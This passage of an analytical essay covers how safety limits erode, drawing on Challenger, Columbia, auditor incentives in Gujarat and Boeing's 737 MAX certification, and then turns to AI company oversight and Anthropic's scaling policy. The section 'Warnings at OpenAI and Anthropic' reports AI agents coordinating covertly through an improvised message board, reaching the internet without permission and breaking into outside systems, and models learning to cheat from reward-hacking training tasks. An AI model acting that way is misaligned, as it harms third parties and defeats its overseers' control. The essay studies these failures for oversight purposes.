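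Vaughan writes that everyone at the agency knew about the O-ring problem, but several witnesses told the Commission otherwise. NASA's chief engineer said he would have insisted on a design change in 1982 had he known that the backup was unreliable, and the officials who ran the final review for Challenger did not know about the launch constraint or its six waivers. The two accounts are compatible if senior people had heard of the damage but not how bad it was, which is roughly what structural secrecy predicts. But structural secrecy cannot explain everything. Stanley Reinartz, who managed shuttle projects at Marshall, confirmed that he had personally decided not to take Thiokol's objection to the next level, and a different manager might have passed it on.

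### What 24 safe launches prove

The shuttle had flown 24 times without a disaster before Challenger, and NASA's confidence rested partly on that record. Suppose the risk was 2% per launch, which would mean losing a crew about once in 50 flights. The chance of 24 safe launches in a row is then

0.98²⁴ ≈ 0.62

A vehicle that dangerous would therefore produce NASA's record 62% of the time. At 95% confidence, the record rules out only risks that would produce such a run less than one time in 20. Solving (1 − *p*)²⁴ = 0.05 gives *p* ≈ 0.12, so 24 successes exclude only risks above about 12% per launch.

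The record should still have changed people's minds a little. Someone who first thought that risks of 2% and 0.1% per launch were equally likely would have lowered the probability of the 2% risk from 50% to 39% after 24 safe launches.

Even this calculation is too favourable, because it treats all launches as alike. None of the 24 earlier launches had joints colder than 53°F, and Challenger's were at about 31°F. Counting only disasters also leaves out the most useful information NASA had, which was the condition of the rings it recovered. A flight that returned with a burned seal went into the record as a success, although the damage was also a warning.

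### Columbia, 17 years later

On 1 February 2003 the shuttle Columbia broke up on its return to Earth, killing another crew of seven. A piece of insulating foam had struck its wing during launch. Foam had hit shuttles for years. Shortly after the accident, the programme's manager said of such debris, "We were comfortable with it." The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found a "pattern of acceptance" across NASA, which had tolerated the foam strikes without enough engineering justification.

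NASA had made extensive changes after Challenger, and Vaughan gives several reasons why they did not prevent a repetition. The Commission had overlooked some of the causes, including the outside budget decisions that led NASA to cut its safety staff. The Commission had also asked for a safety office with direct authority over safety work throughout the agency, but NASA's new office lacked that authority, and the local safety offices still got their money from the activities they oversaw. Other changes did take effect but later decayed, and only these are cases of erosion. When budgets tightened, NASA cut safety staff again and handed more of the work to contractors, and the growing number of safe flights made the cuts look reasonable.

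The Lawrence Journal-World's *Investigators find ‘echoes’ of previous shuttle disaster* reports 87 missions between the two shuttle accidents. That run of flights is much longer than the first, but 87 safe flights still rule out only accident risks above about 3.4% per launch.

Columbia is not an independent test of Vaughan's theory, although it looks like strong confirmation because the same pattern led to a second disaster through a different part. Vaughan worked on the board's staff, and *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight*, a NASA history volume, says that she largely wrote the chapter comparing the two accidents. The conclusion that they had the same organisational causes therefore depends to some extent on her interpretation, though the long history of foam strikes does not.

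### Two other accounts of drift

The Danish engineer Jens Rasmussen offered a more general model in *Risk Management in a Dynamic Society* (1997). He pictured work as moving within a space that has three boundaries. The organisation goes bankrupt beyond the first, its staff cannot cope with the workload beyond the second, and accidents can happen beyond the third. Managers push the work away from bankruptcy by cutting costs, and staff push it away from overload by finding easier ways to do things. Both pressures tend to move it towards the third boundary. People constantly try small variations in how they work and keep those that save money or effort. Because safeguards overlap, they can cross the third boundary without noticing until another safeguard also fails.

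Scott Snook's *Friendly Fire* (2000) examines an accident over northern Iraq in 1994, in which two American fighter jets shot down two American army helicopters, killing 26 people. Under the written plan, fighters would sweep the area before other aircraft entered. Helicopter crews had long been entering before the sweep, and they used a different radio frequency from the fighters. This worked well enough from day to day, but the fighter pilots relied on the written plan. When they met two helicopters that, under the plan, shouldn't have been there yet, they took them for Iraqi ones. Snook calls this slow separation of local practice from written procedure "practical drift".

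In Vaughan's account, people discuss the deviation openly, write down their reasons and change the official view of what is acceptable. In Rasmussen's model, steady pressure to reduce cost and effort is enough, without any change of belief. Vaughan also gives production pressure a large role. The crews Snook studied adapted separately, without agreeing on a new standard with anyone, and the danger was that each assumed the others still followed the plan.

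An auditor reading NASA's waivers could have followed the O-ring problem from one year to the next. An auditor would have found little written about the helicopters, because informal habits leave no waivers, and would have had to compare actual flights with the plan. Rasmussen's model is the hardest to test, because it is often unclear where the safety boundary lies until someone has crossed it.

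### Disasters chosen in hindsight

Vaughan and Snook both began with a disaster and worked backwards, so their studies cannot show how often relaxing a rule leads to harm. Suppose that 1,000 organisations relax a safety rule after good experience, and that ten of them later have a serious accident. A researcher who studies only those ten will find a relaxed rule every time, but would have found the same in the other 990. Vaughan acknowledges part of this difficulty when she warns that hindsight after Columbia hides the mistakes that NASA's earlier reforms prevented.

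The missing cases matter because relaxing a rule after good experience is sometimes right. Shuttles came back from every mission with anomalies on many parts, and NASA could not have kept flying if it had grounded the fleet for each one. A fair test of the theory would include the anomalies that NASA accepted without harm. It would also include what researchers call high-reliability organisations, which run dangerous technology for years with few accidents.

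The O-ring decision of 1984 is hard to judge. The file that spring contained a suspected cause, a calculated limit and a laboratory test beyond that limit, which is roughly what adaptation looks like. But the margin was only 0.005 inches and Marshall engineers doubted Thiokol's figures, so the case was weak, though not absurd. What happened in 1985 is much harder to defend. Once a ring had lost nearly twice the calculated maximum, approval should have lapsed until someone re-examined the calculation for every joint. Mulloy's explanation covered the nozzle joints. Sally Ride, an astronaut on the Commission, asked him why an analysis that had failed for one kind of joint should still hold for the other, and he had no good answer.

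One sign that an organisation relaxed a rule because it learned something is that it says in advance what would make it restore the rule, and restores it when that happens. Another is that its reasons for the change include a test whose result could have counted against it. A safe record alone is much weaker evidence, particularly over a few dozen trials.

Testing the theory itself would take a larger study. Researchers could collect every waiver an organisation granted over several years, remove any information about what happened afterwards, and ask independent engineers to rate the reasoning. If Vaughan is right, the poorly reasoned waivers should come in sequences, each citing the last, and should lead to more failures than the rest. If they turned out as harmless as the well-reasoned ones, normalization would mostly be an explanation that people apply in hindsight, after accidents.

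### Warnings at OpenAI and Anthropic

In August 2026 two AI companies published accounts of how their models had broken into other organisations' computers during security tests. Both companies had seen signs of trouble beforehand, so it is reasonable to ask whether they had come to treat those signs as normal.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that in late May one internal team noticed that agents supposed to work separately were leaving each other messages, and that some had reached the internet without permission. OpenAI's longer technical report describes a security alert on 27 June, which responders traced to agents in a security test. They found the improvised message board, but the staff on call advised that the test need not stop. On 5 July another alert led responders to a serious compromise of an internal system, which they took offline that day.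 The leaders of that response did not know about the message board or understand its significance. Security tests resumed on 7 July, and between 11 and 13 July the agents broke into Hugging Face.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) presents this as a failure to act on several warnings. OpenAI says that, "with the benefit of hindsight", some early signals could have triggered an earlier response, and that it is still reviewing its procedures. Outsiders cannot easily judge how bad the failure was. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI asked two independent research groups, METR and Redwood Research, to analyse only the events of 7 to 13 July, a period that excludes the warnings in May and June.

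Structural secrecy fits this sequence better than normalization of deviance does, because knowledge held in one part of the company did not reach the people making decisions in another. The production pressure in Rasmussen's model also fits better, if the employees who told The New York Times that executives put speed before monitoring are right. Normalization of deviance would require a series of decisions in which staff recognised a breach and accepted it because earlier breaches had done no harm, and this sequence doesn't show that. Only the advice of 27 June comes close, and a week later the company treated a more serious compromise as a fault and acted on it.

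Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) discusses incidents in which its Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems. The company partly blames its training tasks, because a task that rewards cheating can teach a model to cheat. Automated monitors flagged suspect tasks, and human reviewers decided what to do about them. By spring 2026, Anthropic was creating tasks faster than it could check them, and some reviewers dismissed valid flags as false positives. As a result, flawed tasks stayed in training longer than they should have.

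Dismissed flags could reflect normalization, or the overload and habituation that affect anyone who handles too many alerts. Anthropic gives no figures for how often reviewers dismissed flags over time, or why. Its response in April also looks unlike NASA's in 1985. It stopped changes to its training tasks for about a month, flagged more than 10% of the tasks and put those back only after repairs. It also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, whereas NASA had cut its safety staff as flights increased. But these measures largely missed the evaluations in which the incidents occurred. Anthropic watched some high-risk evaluations in real time but generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts afterwards.

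The closest parallel with Challenger is that Anthropic had already described both behaviours it blames. Its system cards, the reports it publishes with new models, covered a tendency to explain away evidence that a test was real and a willingness to do harm for the sake of a narrow task. Publishing a known flaw and releasing the model anyway can be the first step in normalising the flaw, or it can be honest reporting of a flaw that looked minor. Anthropic says in a follow-up that its checks before release gave no warning of misalignment this severe. This favours the second reading, though the company is judging its own work. An outsider could tell which reading is right from records of each time staff saw an agent exceed its permissions, what they decided and why.

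### An old approval for a changed system

NASA defended flying without a reliable backup ring partly by citing the Titan III, an Air Force rocket with a single ring in each joint. By 1984 Titans had flown more than a thousand such joints without a failure. But Titan's insulation fitted tightly enough to keep most of the hot gas away from the ring, while the shuttle relied only on putty, and the shuttle's longer joint bent more easily. The engineer who reminded NASA of Titan's record thought the shuttle's joint more likely to fail. Even if Titan's record had applied fully to the shuttle, a thousand successes would rule out only failure risks above about 0.3% per joint, or about 1.8% per launch, since each shuttle had six such joints.

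AI systems change more often than rockets do, and the people who approved a system may not recognise that something has changed. Erpenbach's *Board Oversight of AI* describes a company that approves a model for summarising documents and later uses it to rank or screen them. In other cases the supplier updates the model, or staff come to rely on advice they once checked. The approval, the paperwork and the risk register entry all stay valid. This is closer to Snook's drift than to Vaughan's normalization, because nobody has noticed the deviation, let alone accepted it.

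Erpenbach proposes a "functional continuity review", a periodic check that the system still influences the same decision and carries the same risk as when the company approved it. A change of supplier or a major update could also reopen the approval. OpenAI concluded something similar from its own incident: a company cannot establish a security guarantee once and rely on it afterwards. Deciding which changes count as major is difficult. If every update triggers a review, reviewers will get many requests, most of them harmless, and start approving them by habit. If only major updates do, someone has to judge which those are, and that person will often work for the team that wants to release the update.

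## What happens when auditors depend on those they audit?

Outside auditors can face this problem too, because the organisation under audit usually picks and pays them, even though they don't report to the team that wants the release. The two assessment firms that recommended GCC High, for example, were working for Microsoft. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) write in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* that in every audit market they know of, the client hires the auditor directly. The public sector has some exceptions (in England a central body appoints the auditors of most local councils), but the pattern holds for company accounts and most private factory inspections.

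### The price of an honest report

Suppose an auditor finds a fault that the client would rather keep out of the report. If the auditor reports it, the client may go elsewhere next year. If the auditor leaves it out, someone may find out. An auditor who cared only about money would report honestly if

*q* · *L* ≥ *m* · *δF* / (1 − *δ*)

On the left, *q* is the probability that someone exposes a false report, and *L* is what the auditor then loses in fines, clients or the licence to practise. On the right, *F* is the yearly fee from this client, after costs. The discount factor *δ*, a number between 0 and 1, is the value today of one dollar of next year's fee, allowing for interest and for the chance that the work ends anyway. All future fees together are therefore worth *δF*/(1 − *δ*) today. The term *m* is how much an honest report raises the probability of losing the client.

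With a fee of $100,000 and a discount factor of 0.9, future fees are worth $900,000. If honesty raises the chance of losing the client by 50 percentage points, it costs the auditor $450,000 on average. If exposure would cost $2 million, the chance of exposure, *q*, must be at least 22.5% for honesty to cost no more than lying. If only one false report in ten is exposed, lying costs $200,000 on average, less than half the cost of honesty.

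This explains why an audit is weak. For it to get weaker, one of the terms has to change. The client may become more important to the auditor. If its yearly business doubles to $200,000, *q* has to reach 45%. Or the auditor may become less afraid of being caught. An auditor who at first puts the risk at 30% may lower that to 20% after years without hearing of a colleague in trouble. That is below the threshold, so this auditor now has a reason to lie, even though no rule has changed. Real auditors don't switch this abruptly, and many would be honest without any penalty. But the example shows how a slow change in beliefs could weaken auditing.

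The condition also assumes that a reputation for leniency hurts an auditor. Where clients want leniency, that reputation may bring in business instead, and then only the regulator can make *L* large.

### The Gujarat experiment

Duflo and colleagues tested the effect of changing these incentives. In 1996 the High Court of Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, required highly polluting plants to submit an annual environmental audit. Each plant hired an auditor, who visited three times a year, measured air and water pollution, and sent the results to the Gujarat Pollution Control Board. The rules looked strict. Auditors had to renew their certification every two years, could lose it for a false report, and could not audit the same plant for more than three consecutive years. A plant that submitted no audit risked closure.

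Regulators, auditors and plants all told the researchers that the system produced unreliable information, and the board read the audits mostly as a formality. The plants that disclosed their audit fees paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480), but a proper audit of a typical textile plant would have cost about 40,000 rupees. Many auditors therefore cannot have taken all the measurements they reported.

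Working with the board, the researchers randomly chose about half of the 473 eligible plants in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat to follow new rules in 2009 and 2010. Each of these plants was randomly assigned an auditor instead of choosing its own, and the auditor received a flat 45,000 rupees from a central fund. Engineers from independent colleges then repeated a random 20% of the auditor's readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning the plant. In the second year, the researchers also tied pay to accuracy as measured by these back-checks. The most accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter received 35,000.

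Towards the end of the second year, the same engineers made unannounced visits to plants still under the old rules, so the researchers could compare reported and actual pollution in both groups. For soot and dust from boilers, auditors under the old rules reported that 93% of plants were within the legal limit, but the engineers found 59% of plants above it. Nearly three quarters of the auditors' readings fell between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with 19% of the engineers' readings. The auditors had evidently made up numbers that looked acceptable without looking too good. If the cluster just below the limit had come from plants complying as cheaply as possible, the engineers would have found it too.

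Across all pollutants, auditors under the old rules falsely reported compliance for about 29% of readings. The new rules cut this by roughly 80%, to about 5%, but did not end it. For soot and dust, 39% of readings from auditors under the new rules still fell just below the limit, compared with 14% in the back-checks.

Audit firms that worked under both sets of rules at the same time were 18 percentage points less likely to report compliance at plants under the new rules than at plants under the old ones. This makes it hard to argue that the reform merely attracted more honest firms, or that firms with more money did better work everywhere.

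The experiment cannot show which part of the reform mattered most, because every plant in the reformed group got the whole package. Duflo and colleagues argue that each part depends on the others, and the incentive condition supports this. Random assignment brings *m* close to zero, since a plant cannot dismiss an auditor it did not choose, but the plant could still offer a bribe. Back-checks raise *q*, which makes the bribe more expensive. With back-checks alone, auditors would still have a reason to seem lenient to future clients. Higher pay alone would probably have raised auditors' income without changing their reports.

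### What happened to the pollution

About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured emissions at plants in both groups. Pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower on average at the plants under the new rules. Almost all of the reduction was in water pollution, and it came from the dirtiest plants. The share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed. The 0.21 estimate is sensitive to a few very dirty plants in the comparison group. Capping the most extreme readings reduces it to between 0.11 and 0.14, although the researchers have good reasons to think those readings were real.

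The concentration among the worst polluters is consistent with how the board used its powers. When its inspectors found pollution at more than ten times the limit, it threatened closure or cut off the plant's utilities in over 70% of cases. For plants less than 50% over the limit, it did so in under 10%, so a moderately dirty plant had little to fear from an accurate report. The reform repaired two steps of correction, detecting a problem and raising it, but any action still depended on the regulator.

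The Gujarat study does not by itself show erosion. Nobody measured the auditors' accuracy in 1996, so the old system may have been bad from its first year, and the pollution that auditors reported under it stayed level through both years of the study. In the reformed group, reported pollution fell from season to season during the first year, then jumped at the start of the second, when accuracy began to affect pay. Plants were cleaning up, which explains the fall but not the sudden rise, so auditors were probably still reporting too little at the end of the first year. Reported pollution alone doesn't show whether they had understated it from the beginning or had slipped back as they noticed that inaccurate reports had no consequences.

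Duflo and colleagues followed the reform for only two years, and they warn that back-checkers could eventually start colluding with auditors. They tentatively estimate that the reform cost $1,300 per plant and brought benefits worth $7,300.

### Bias without calculation

*Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence* (Moore, Tetlock and colleagues, 2006) argues that most auditor bias is unconscious. People who want to reach a conclusion examine the evidence against it more critically than the evidence for it, yet believe they are being impartial. The incentive condition instead describes an auditor who knows the truth and decides whether to tell it. The pressure also builds over time. An auditor who accepted a doubtful entry last year cannot easily reject the same entry now without admitting a mistake, and a slightly worse entry no longer looks very different from the one already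 accepted. This resembles Vaughan's account of the O-rings, except that the auditor also has a client to please.

*Why Good Accountants Do Bad Audits* (Bazerman, Loewenstein and Moore, 2002) describes an experiment in which 139 professional auditors judged several ambiguous accounting cases. Those who imagined that the company had hired them were about 30% more likely to find that the accounts followed the rules than those who imagined working for an outside investor. The auditors had no money at stake and no client to lose. The cases were hypothetical, though, and in a real audit the relationship with the client could make the bias stronger, while the threat of a lawsuit could make it weaker.

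If Moore and colleagues are right, penalties are a poor remedy, because they deter only people who know they are doing wrong. The Gujarat results do not settle whether penalties also work against unconscious bias. Duflo and colleagues saw their reform as a test of whether better incentives work on auditors with close ties to a client, and the auditors did respond. But an auditor who invents a reading when the fee is too small to cover the measurement knows the reading is false. An honest auditor who has grown to like a client might respond much less to the same back-checks. Random assignment should help in both cases, since it gives the auditor less reason to want a particular answer.

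### Does familiarity make auditors softer?

Multinational companies use audits to check working conditions at their suppliers' factories. In *Monitoring Global Supply Chains*, Short, Toffel and Hugill (2016) studied almost 17,000 of these audits in 66 countries. Auditors reported fewer violations at factories they had audited before. Factories tend to improve from one audit to the next, but this is unlikely to explain the whole difference, because the analysis controls for the number of audits a factory has already had. More experienced and better trained teams reported more violations.

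This is closer to evidence of erosion than anything in the Gujarat study, because it concerns the same auditor returning to the same place. But nobody re-inspected the factories. The number of reported violations is a kind of objection rate, and returning auditors may report fewer because familiarity has made them lenient or because they now know which apparent violations are harmless.

Evidence from company audits is mixed on whether auditors become less reliable the longer they work with a client. Geiger and Raghunandan (2002) found that, among American companies that went bankrupt, auditors had more often failed to warn of trouble in their early years with a client. Myers, Myers and Omer (2003) found that companies' reported profits look less manipulated when the audit firm has been there longer. But Carey and Simnett (2006) found that in Australia, auditors were less likely to warn that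 a struggling company might fail when the individual partner in charge had served for a long time.

These results may not conflict. An audit firm accumulates files and knowledge of the client, while attachment forms between people, so a long relationship could improve the firm's work but harm the partner's. Selection bias also affects all three studies. Clients that quarrel with their auditors leave, and auditors drop some risky ones, so the long relationships that remain are not a representative sample.

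Forced changes of auditor are more informative, because neither side chooses when the relationship ends. Italy has long limited audit firms to nine years with a listed client, in three terms of three years each. The client can decline to renew after the first or second term, but the auditor must leave after the third. Cameran, Prencipe and Trombetta (2016) found that auditors became more conservative in the last term.

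The incentive condition predicts this. With the numbers used earlier, an auditor in the first of nine years has eight more fees to protect, worth about $513,000 today, so the risk of exposure, *q*, must reach about 12.8%. In the ninth year the auditor has no future fees to lose, so even a small risk is enough. Cameran, Francis and colleagues (2015) found that audits in Italy were worse in the first three years after a change of auditor than later, as one would expect if new auditors need time to learn.

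Lennox, Wu and Zhang (2014) had unusually good data from China, which included the corrections that auditors made clients enter before publishing their accounts. When a partner had to rotate off a client, corrections increased in the departing partner's last year and in the successor's first. The departing partner knew that somebody new would soon read the files, which raises *q*. The study shows no comparable benefit in other years.

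Gujarat had a rotation rule too, but it evidently did not keep auditors honest. After three years, a plant could replace one lenient auditor with another who had the same reason to please it. Rotation seems to help when it limits what the client can offer or brings in someone who will check the old work. It does little if the client still chooses the next auditor.

### Boeing's employees as the regulator's reviewers

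Dependence is greatest when the reviewers are on the client's payroll. For decades, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has let employees of aircraft manufacturers certify parts of their employers' designs on its behalf. Under the older system, the FAA appointed these employees, and they dealt directly with its engineers. Under an arrangement the FAA approved for Boeing in 2009, the company selected them and they reported to Boeing managers.

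Boeing's 737 MAX was certified under this arrangement. The aircraft had new software that could push its nose down automatically in response to a single faulty sensor. It did so on two flights, in October 2018 and March 2019, and both crashed, killing 346 people. The House Transportation Committee's final report on the aircraft (2020) describes a 2012 simulator test in which a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when the software activated by mistake, and judged the outcome catastrophic. According to the committee, Boeing employees authorised to act for the FAA knew of this result and did not pass it on. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of respondents in this role said they had perceived undue pressure.

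When a reviewer detects a fault but doesn't raise it, the failure is in *r*, the second step of correction. The incentive condition helps explain this if we read *F* as a salary. A Boeing engineer who delayed the MAX risked their career, while one who stayed quiet would probably face no consequences. The survey doesn't show how often pressure changed a decision, and people who felt pressured may have been more likely to respond.

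The FAA delegated more work to Boeing as the project went on. The Transportation Department's inspector general found that by November 2016, Boeing's own unit was responsible for 79 of the 91 plans for showing that the aircraft met the rules. The FAA's policy was to delegate more as its confidence grew, so the increase could in principle be adaptation. But Boeing had made the software considerably more powerful that year, and key FAA certification engineers did not know, so their confidence was based on the earlier version.

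The argument for delegation is serious. Nobody outside Boeing understood the aircraft as well as its own engineers, and flying became much safer during the decades in which the FAA relied on manufacturers' staff. The agency's acting head told Congress in 2019 that doing all the work itself would require about 10,000 more employees. These are good reasons to use the company's engineers as a source of expertise, but they don't justify letting its managers choose those engineers and decide how their careers go.

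### Who audits AI companies?

The Decoder reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, cited the FAA in a recent essay as an example for AI regulation to follow. Under his proposal, AI models would have to pass a technical inspection by qualified third parties before release, and a government agency could block unsafe ones. No such system exists yet. In late 2026, developers still chose their evaluators and decided how much to show them. For example, when OpenAI commissioned two outside groups to investigate the Hugging Face attack, it limited their analysis to a single week.

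The most ambitious attempt to change this is the embedded evaluator, an outsider who works inside the company with roughly the access of an employee. In September, Amodei (2026) committed Anthropic to the idea in *We Must Pace the Frontier* and called on governments to require it of other developers. The evaluators would check whether a company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess how it trains its models. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company would adopt the approach too, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*.

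Anthropic announced the first such team on 15 October. Six employees of METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced models, now have company computers, office space and access to internal systems (CNA, *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*). They cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Anthropic has given up any veto over what METR publishes about Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices, but it can require redactions in narrow categories defined in advance. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, without revealing the content (Infobae, *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado*, 2026).

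These terms followed negotiations. Earlier that week, Reuters had reported that Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what outside reviewers could publish because they feared leaks of trade secrets. A person familiar with the talks told Reuters that Anthropic had recently become more open. The day before the announcement, METR had proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff, timely publication, and openness about redactions and limits on access.

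Other evaluators have weaker rights. Anthropic is setting up three tiers of evaluators, and METR is the only one in the highest. Evaluators in the middle tier get less access but can also publish without approval. Those in the lowest tier examine a narrow question and need Anthropic's permission to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is in the lowest tier and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report.

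The White House Accord on Super Intelligence covers more companies in less detail. President Trump and the heads of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed it in late September. According to the text reproduced in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, each company promises to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" who assesses whether its controls are "operating as intended". An independent committee of the company's board receives the auditor's reports. The accord is voluntary, and Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that it names no government-appointed auditor and sets no testing method.

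| | Who picks the auditor | Who pays | Who checks the auditor | Who gets the findings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat, old rules | The plant | The plant | The regulator, rarely | Plant and regulator |
| Gujarat, new rules | Researchers, at random | A central fund | Independent engineers, on 20% of readings | Plant and regulator |
| METR at Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic's criteria rule out financial dependence on it | No designated body | The public, after redactions |
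| White House Accord | The company | Not specified | Not specified | A committee of the company's board |

The accord's auditor clause is the weakest in this comparison. It lets the company choose and pay its auditor, and replace one who proves difficult, which is essentially the old Gujarat system without the regulator. The wording about controls "operating as intended" also lets the company set the standard, because the company decides what is intended. An auditor could truthfully confirm that a weak control works as designed. The board committee is a real addition, provided its members are willing to confront management.

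METR's position at Anthropic is much stronger than that of the auditors in Gujarat. METR can publish its findings without a veto, while the Gujarat auditors' reports went only to the plant and the regulator. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic also requires evaluators to have no stake in the company and not to depend on it financially or operationally. But Anthropic chose METR, and no outside body repeats a sample of METR's work. If METR missed a problem or understated it, the public would probably learn of it only after an incident.

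Legislation could fill some of these gaps. Anthropic has supported Illinois's SB 315, which The Decoder groups with California's SB-53 and New York's RAISE Act as transparency bills. Amodei now argues that transparency is not enough, and in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) he proposes that the law also cover auditing and embedded evaluators. A statute can penalize false reports, which a voluntary accord cannot. However, Gujarat's old system was also compulsory, and it failed even though plants could be closed for skipping the audit and auditors could lose their certification for lying. SB 315 and any law that follows it should therefore be judged first on who appoints and pays the auditor, which a disclosure duty alone leaves to the developer, and only then on the size of the fines.

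### When the fee is access

A nonprofit that takes no money from a developer can still depend on it. METR's work requires access to the most advanced models, and only a few companies have them. The incentive condition can include this dependence if *F* stands for the yearly value of access. That value could be very high for an organisation whose reputation, staff and donations depend on knowing what happens inside the leading companies. Anthropic cannot veto a harsh report, but nothing announced so far obliges it to continue METR's access for any particular length of time.

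The tiers create a similar incentive for lower-tier reviewers. Anthropic has said it will consider giving SecureBio more access and broader publication rights after the current review. That may be a sensible way to build trust with an organisation new to such work, but it means the company under review decides whether to promote the reviewer just after reading the review. Nobody has shown that this influences SecureBio, which has already published a pilot review of an earlier report. A simple safeguard would be to fix the conditions for promotion in advance and leave the decision to someone else.

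METR has more to lose from a false report than a Gujarat auditor did. It would gain nothing from being known as lenient, since its donors and readers want accurate findings, and Anthropic would get little benefit from an endorsement that nobody believed. Duflo and colleagues also suggest that auditors guard their reputations better in markets with few competitors, and very few organisations can do what METR does. But they add that American experience shows this is not enough without a regulator. Commercial evaluators are probably the most exposed to the problem the Gujarat auditors had. Anthropic is also working with Faculty, which is owned by the consultancy Accenture, and consultancies normally hope to sell their clients more work.

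### The case for staying close

An auditor who is kept at a distance and visits for two weeks sees what the company has prepared, and may not understand it. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes Amodei's claim that embedded evaluators can check "at the level of nuts and bolts" whether a company follows the practices it describes. This is plausible, because someone who reads internal messages and talks to engineers at lunch is more likely to notice an improvised message board among agents, or a reviewer who dismisses valid flags, than someone who reads a finished report. The new auditors in Italy did worse in their first three years even though they were examining accounts, which change far less from year to year than AI training does.

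A small team can also be given more access than it can use. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs says, "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab." He expects the team to spend most of its time keeping up with documents. His company sells security services, so he has some interest in arguing for more testing, but Anthropic's own experience supports his point. Even with far more people, it could not check its training tasks as fast as it created them in the spring.

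Both Amodei and Anthropic compare embedded evaluators to bank examiners, whom regulators station inside the largest banks. The comparison supports the case for closeness, but it omits the most important difference, which is that a bank cannot choose or dismiss its examiners because they work for a public authority with legal powers. Krell adds that examiners come in larger teams and rotate. Even so, after the financial crisis the Federal Reserve Bank of New York commissioned a review by the finance professor David Beim (2009), which found the Bank's examiners too deferential to the banks they examined, an early sign of what economists call regulatory capture. Examiners still want to get along with the people they see every day, even when those people cannot dismiss them.

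Auditors can stay with a client for a long time without the client controlling whether they stay. The evidence on familiarity concerns the length of the relationship, and the evidence from Gujarat concerns who controls it. Duflo and colleagues suggest something similar, saying that assignments of more than one year may be better where auditors need time to learn a client's affairs. An AI evaluator could serve a fixed term of, say, four years, with no renewal and no early dismissal by the developer. In the incentive condition, *m* would then be zero from the first day, and the evaluator would still have time to learn. A second organisation could repeat a random share of the evaluator's tests on the same version of the model. This would be easier in one respect than in Gujarat, because a factory's smoke changes between visits and a saved model doesn't.

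Future employment would remain a problem. Frontier developers would like to hire people who can assess frontier models, and an embedded evaluator may have that in mind while writing the report. A waiting period after the term would reduce the temptation, but it would also make the job less attractive, and few people can do it. The shortage of evaluators also limits random assignment. Gujarat had 42 audit firms to draw on in the first year, and interest exceeded the number of places. If only two or three organisations can evaluate a frontier model, assigning them at random offers little protection, and the main protection is that the developer cannot end the appointment.

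## Why do AI companies loosen their own limits?

Even an evaluator whom the developer cannot dismiss needs a standard to measure the developer against. For the most dangerous capabilities, that standard is usually the developer's own safety framework, which the developer can rewrite. Anthropic published nine versions of its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, between September 2023 and July 2026. In one of them, it dropped its best-known commitment, to pause if its safeguards fell behind its models.

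### From a pause to a plan

The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) sorted safeguards into AI Safety Levels, or ASLs, each stricter than the one before. Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI.

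By May 2025 the commitment had specific triggers. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) required ASL-3 safeguards for any model that could significantly help people with a basic technical education make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The safeguards had to withstand persistent attempts at misuse and stop most attackers from stealing the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). If a model in training became as capable as one that needed these safeguards, Anthropic wrote, "we will pause training until we have implemented the ASL-3 Security Standard".

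Anthropic wrote in a footnote to its policy that it "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards" if a rival passed a threshold without equivalent safeguards, or was about to, and so posed a serious risk to the world. It reasoned that its own addition to the risk would then be small. It would also acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to regulate. In 2025, OpenAI added a similar clause to its Preparedness Framework, which lets it adjust its safeguards if a rival releases a comparable system without them. Neither company's written policy, then, committed it to keep its limits regardless of what its rivals did.

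Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which took effect on 24 February 2026, separates what the company will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do to keep catastrophic risk low. Anthropic writes of the industry-wide recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations, both involving models that could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. In the first, Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. It will then wait until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, but it may stop waiting once it no longer believes it has a significant lead. In the second, there is strong evidence that every competitor at that level has strong safety measures. Anthropic will then wait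 until it matches those measures, so it could lose ground only to companies that are also being careful.

In April, version 3.1 added that Anthropic remains free to pause whenever it chooses. Any company has that freedom, so the addition is not a commitment. The change in how the policy treats pausing is only one of several over the years, and some of the others made it stricter.

| Version | Looser | Stricter or new |
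|---|---|---|
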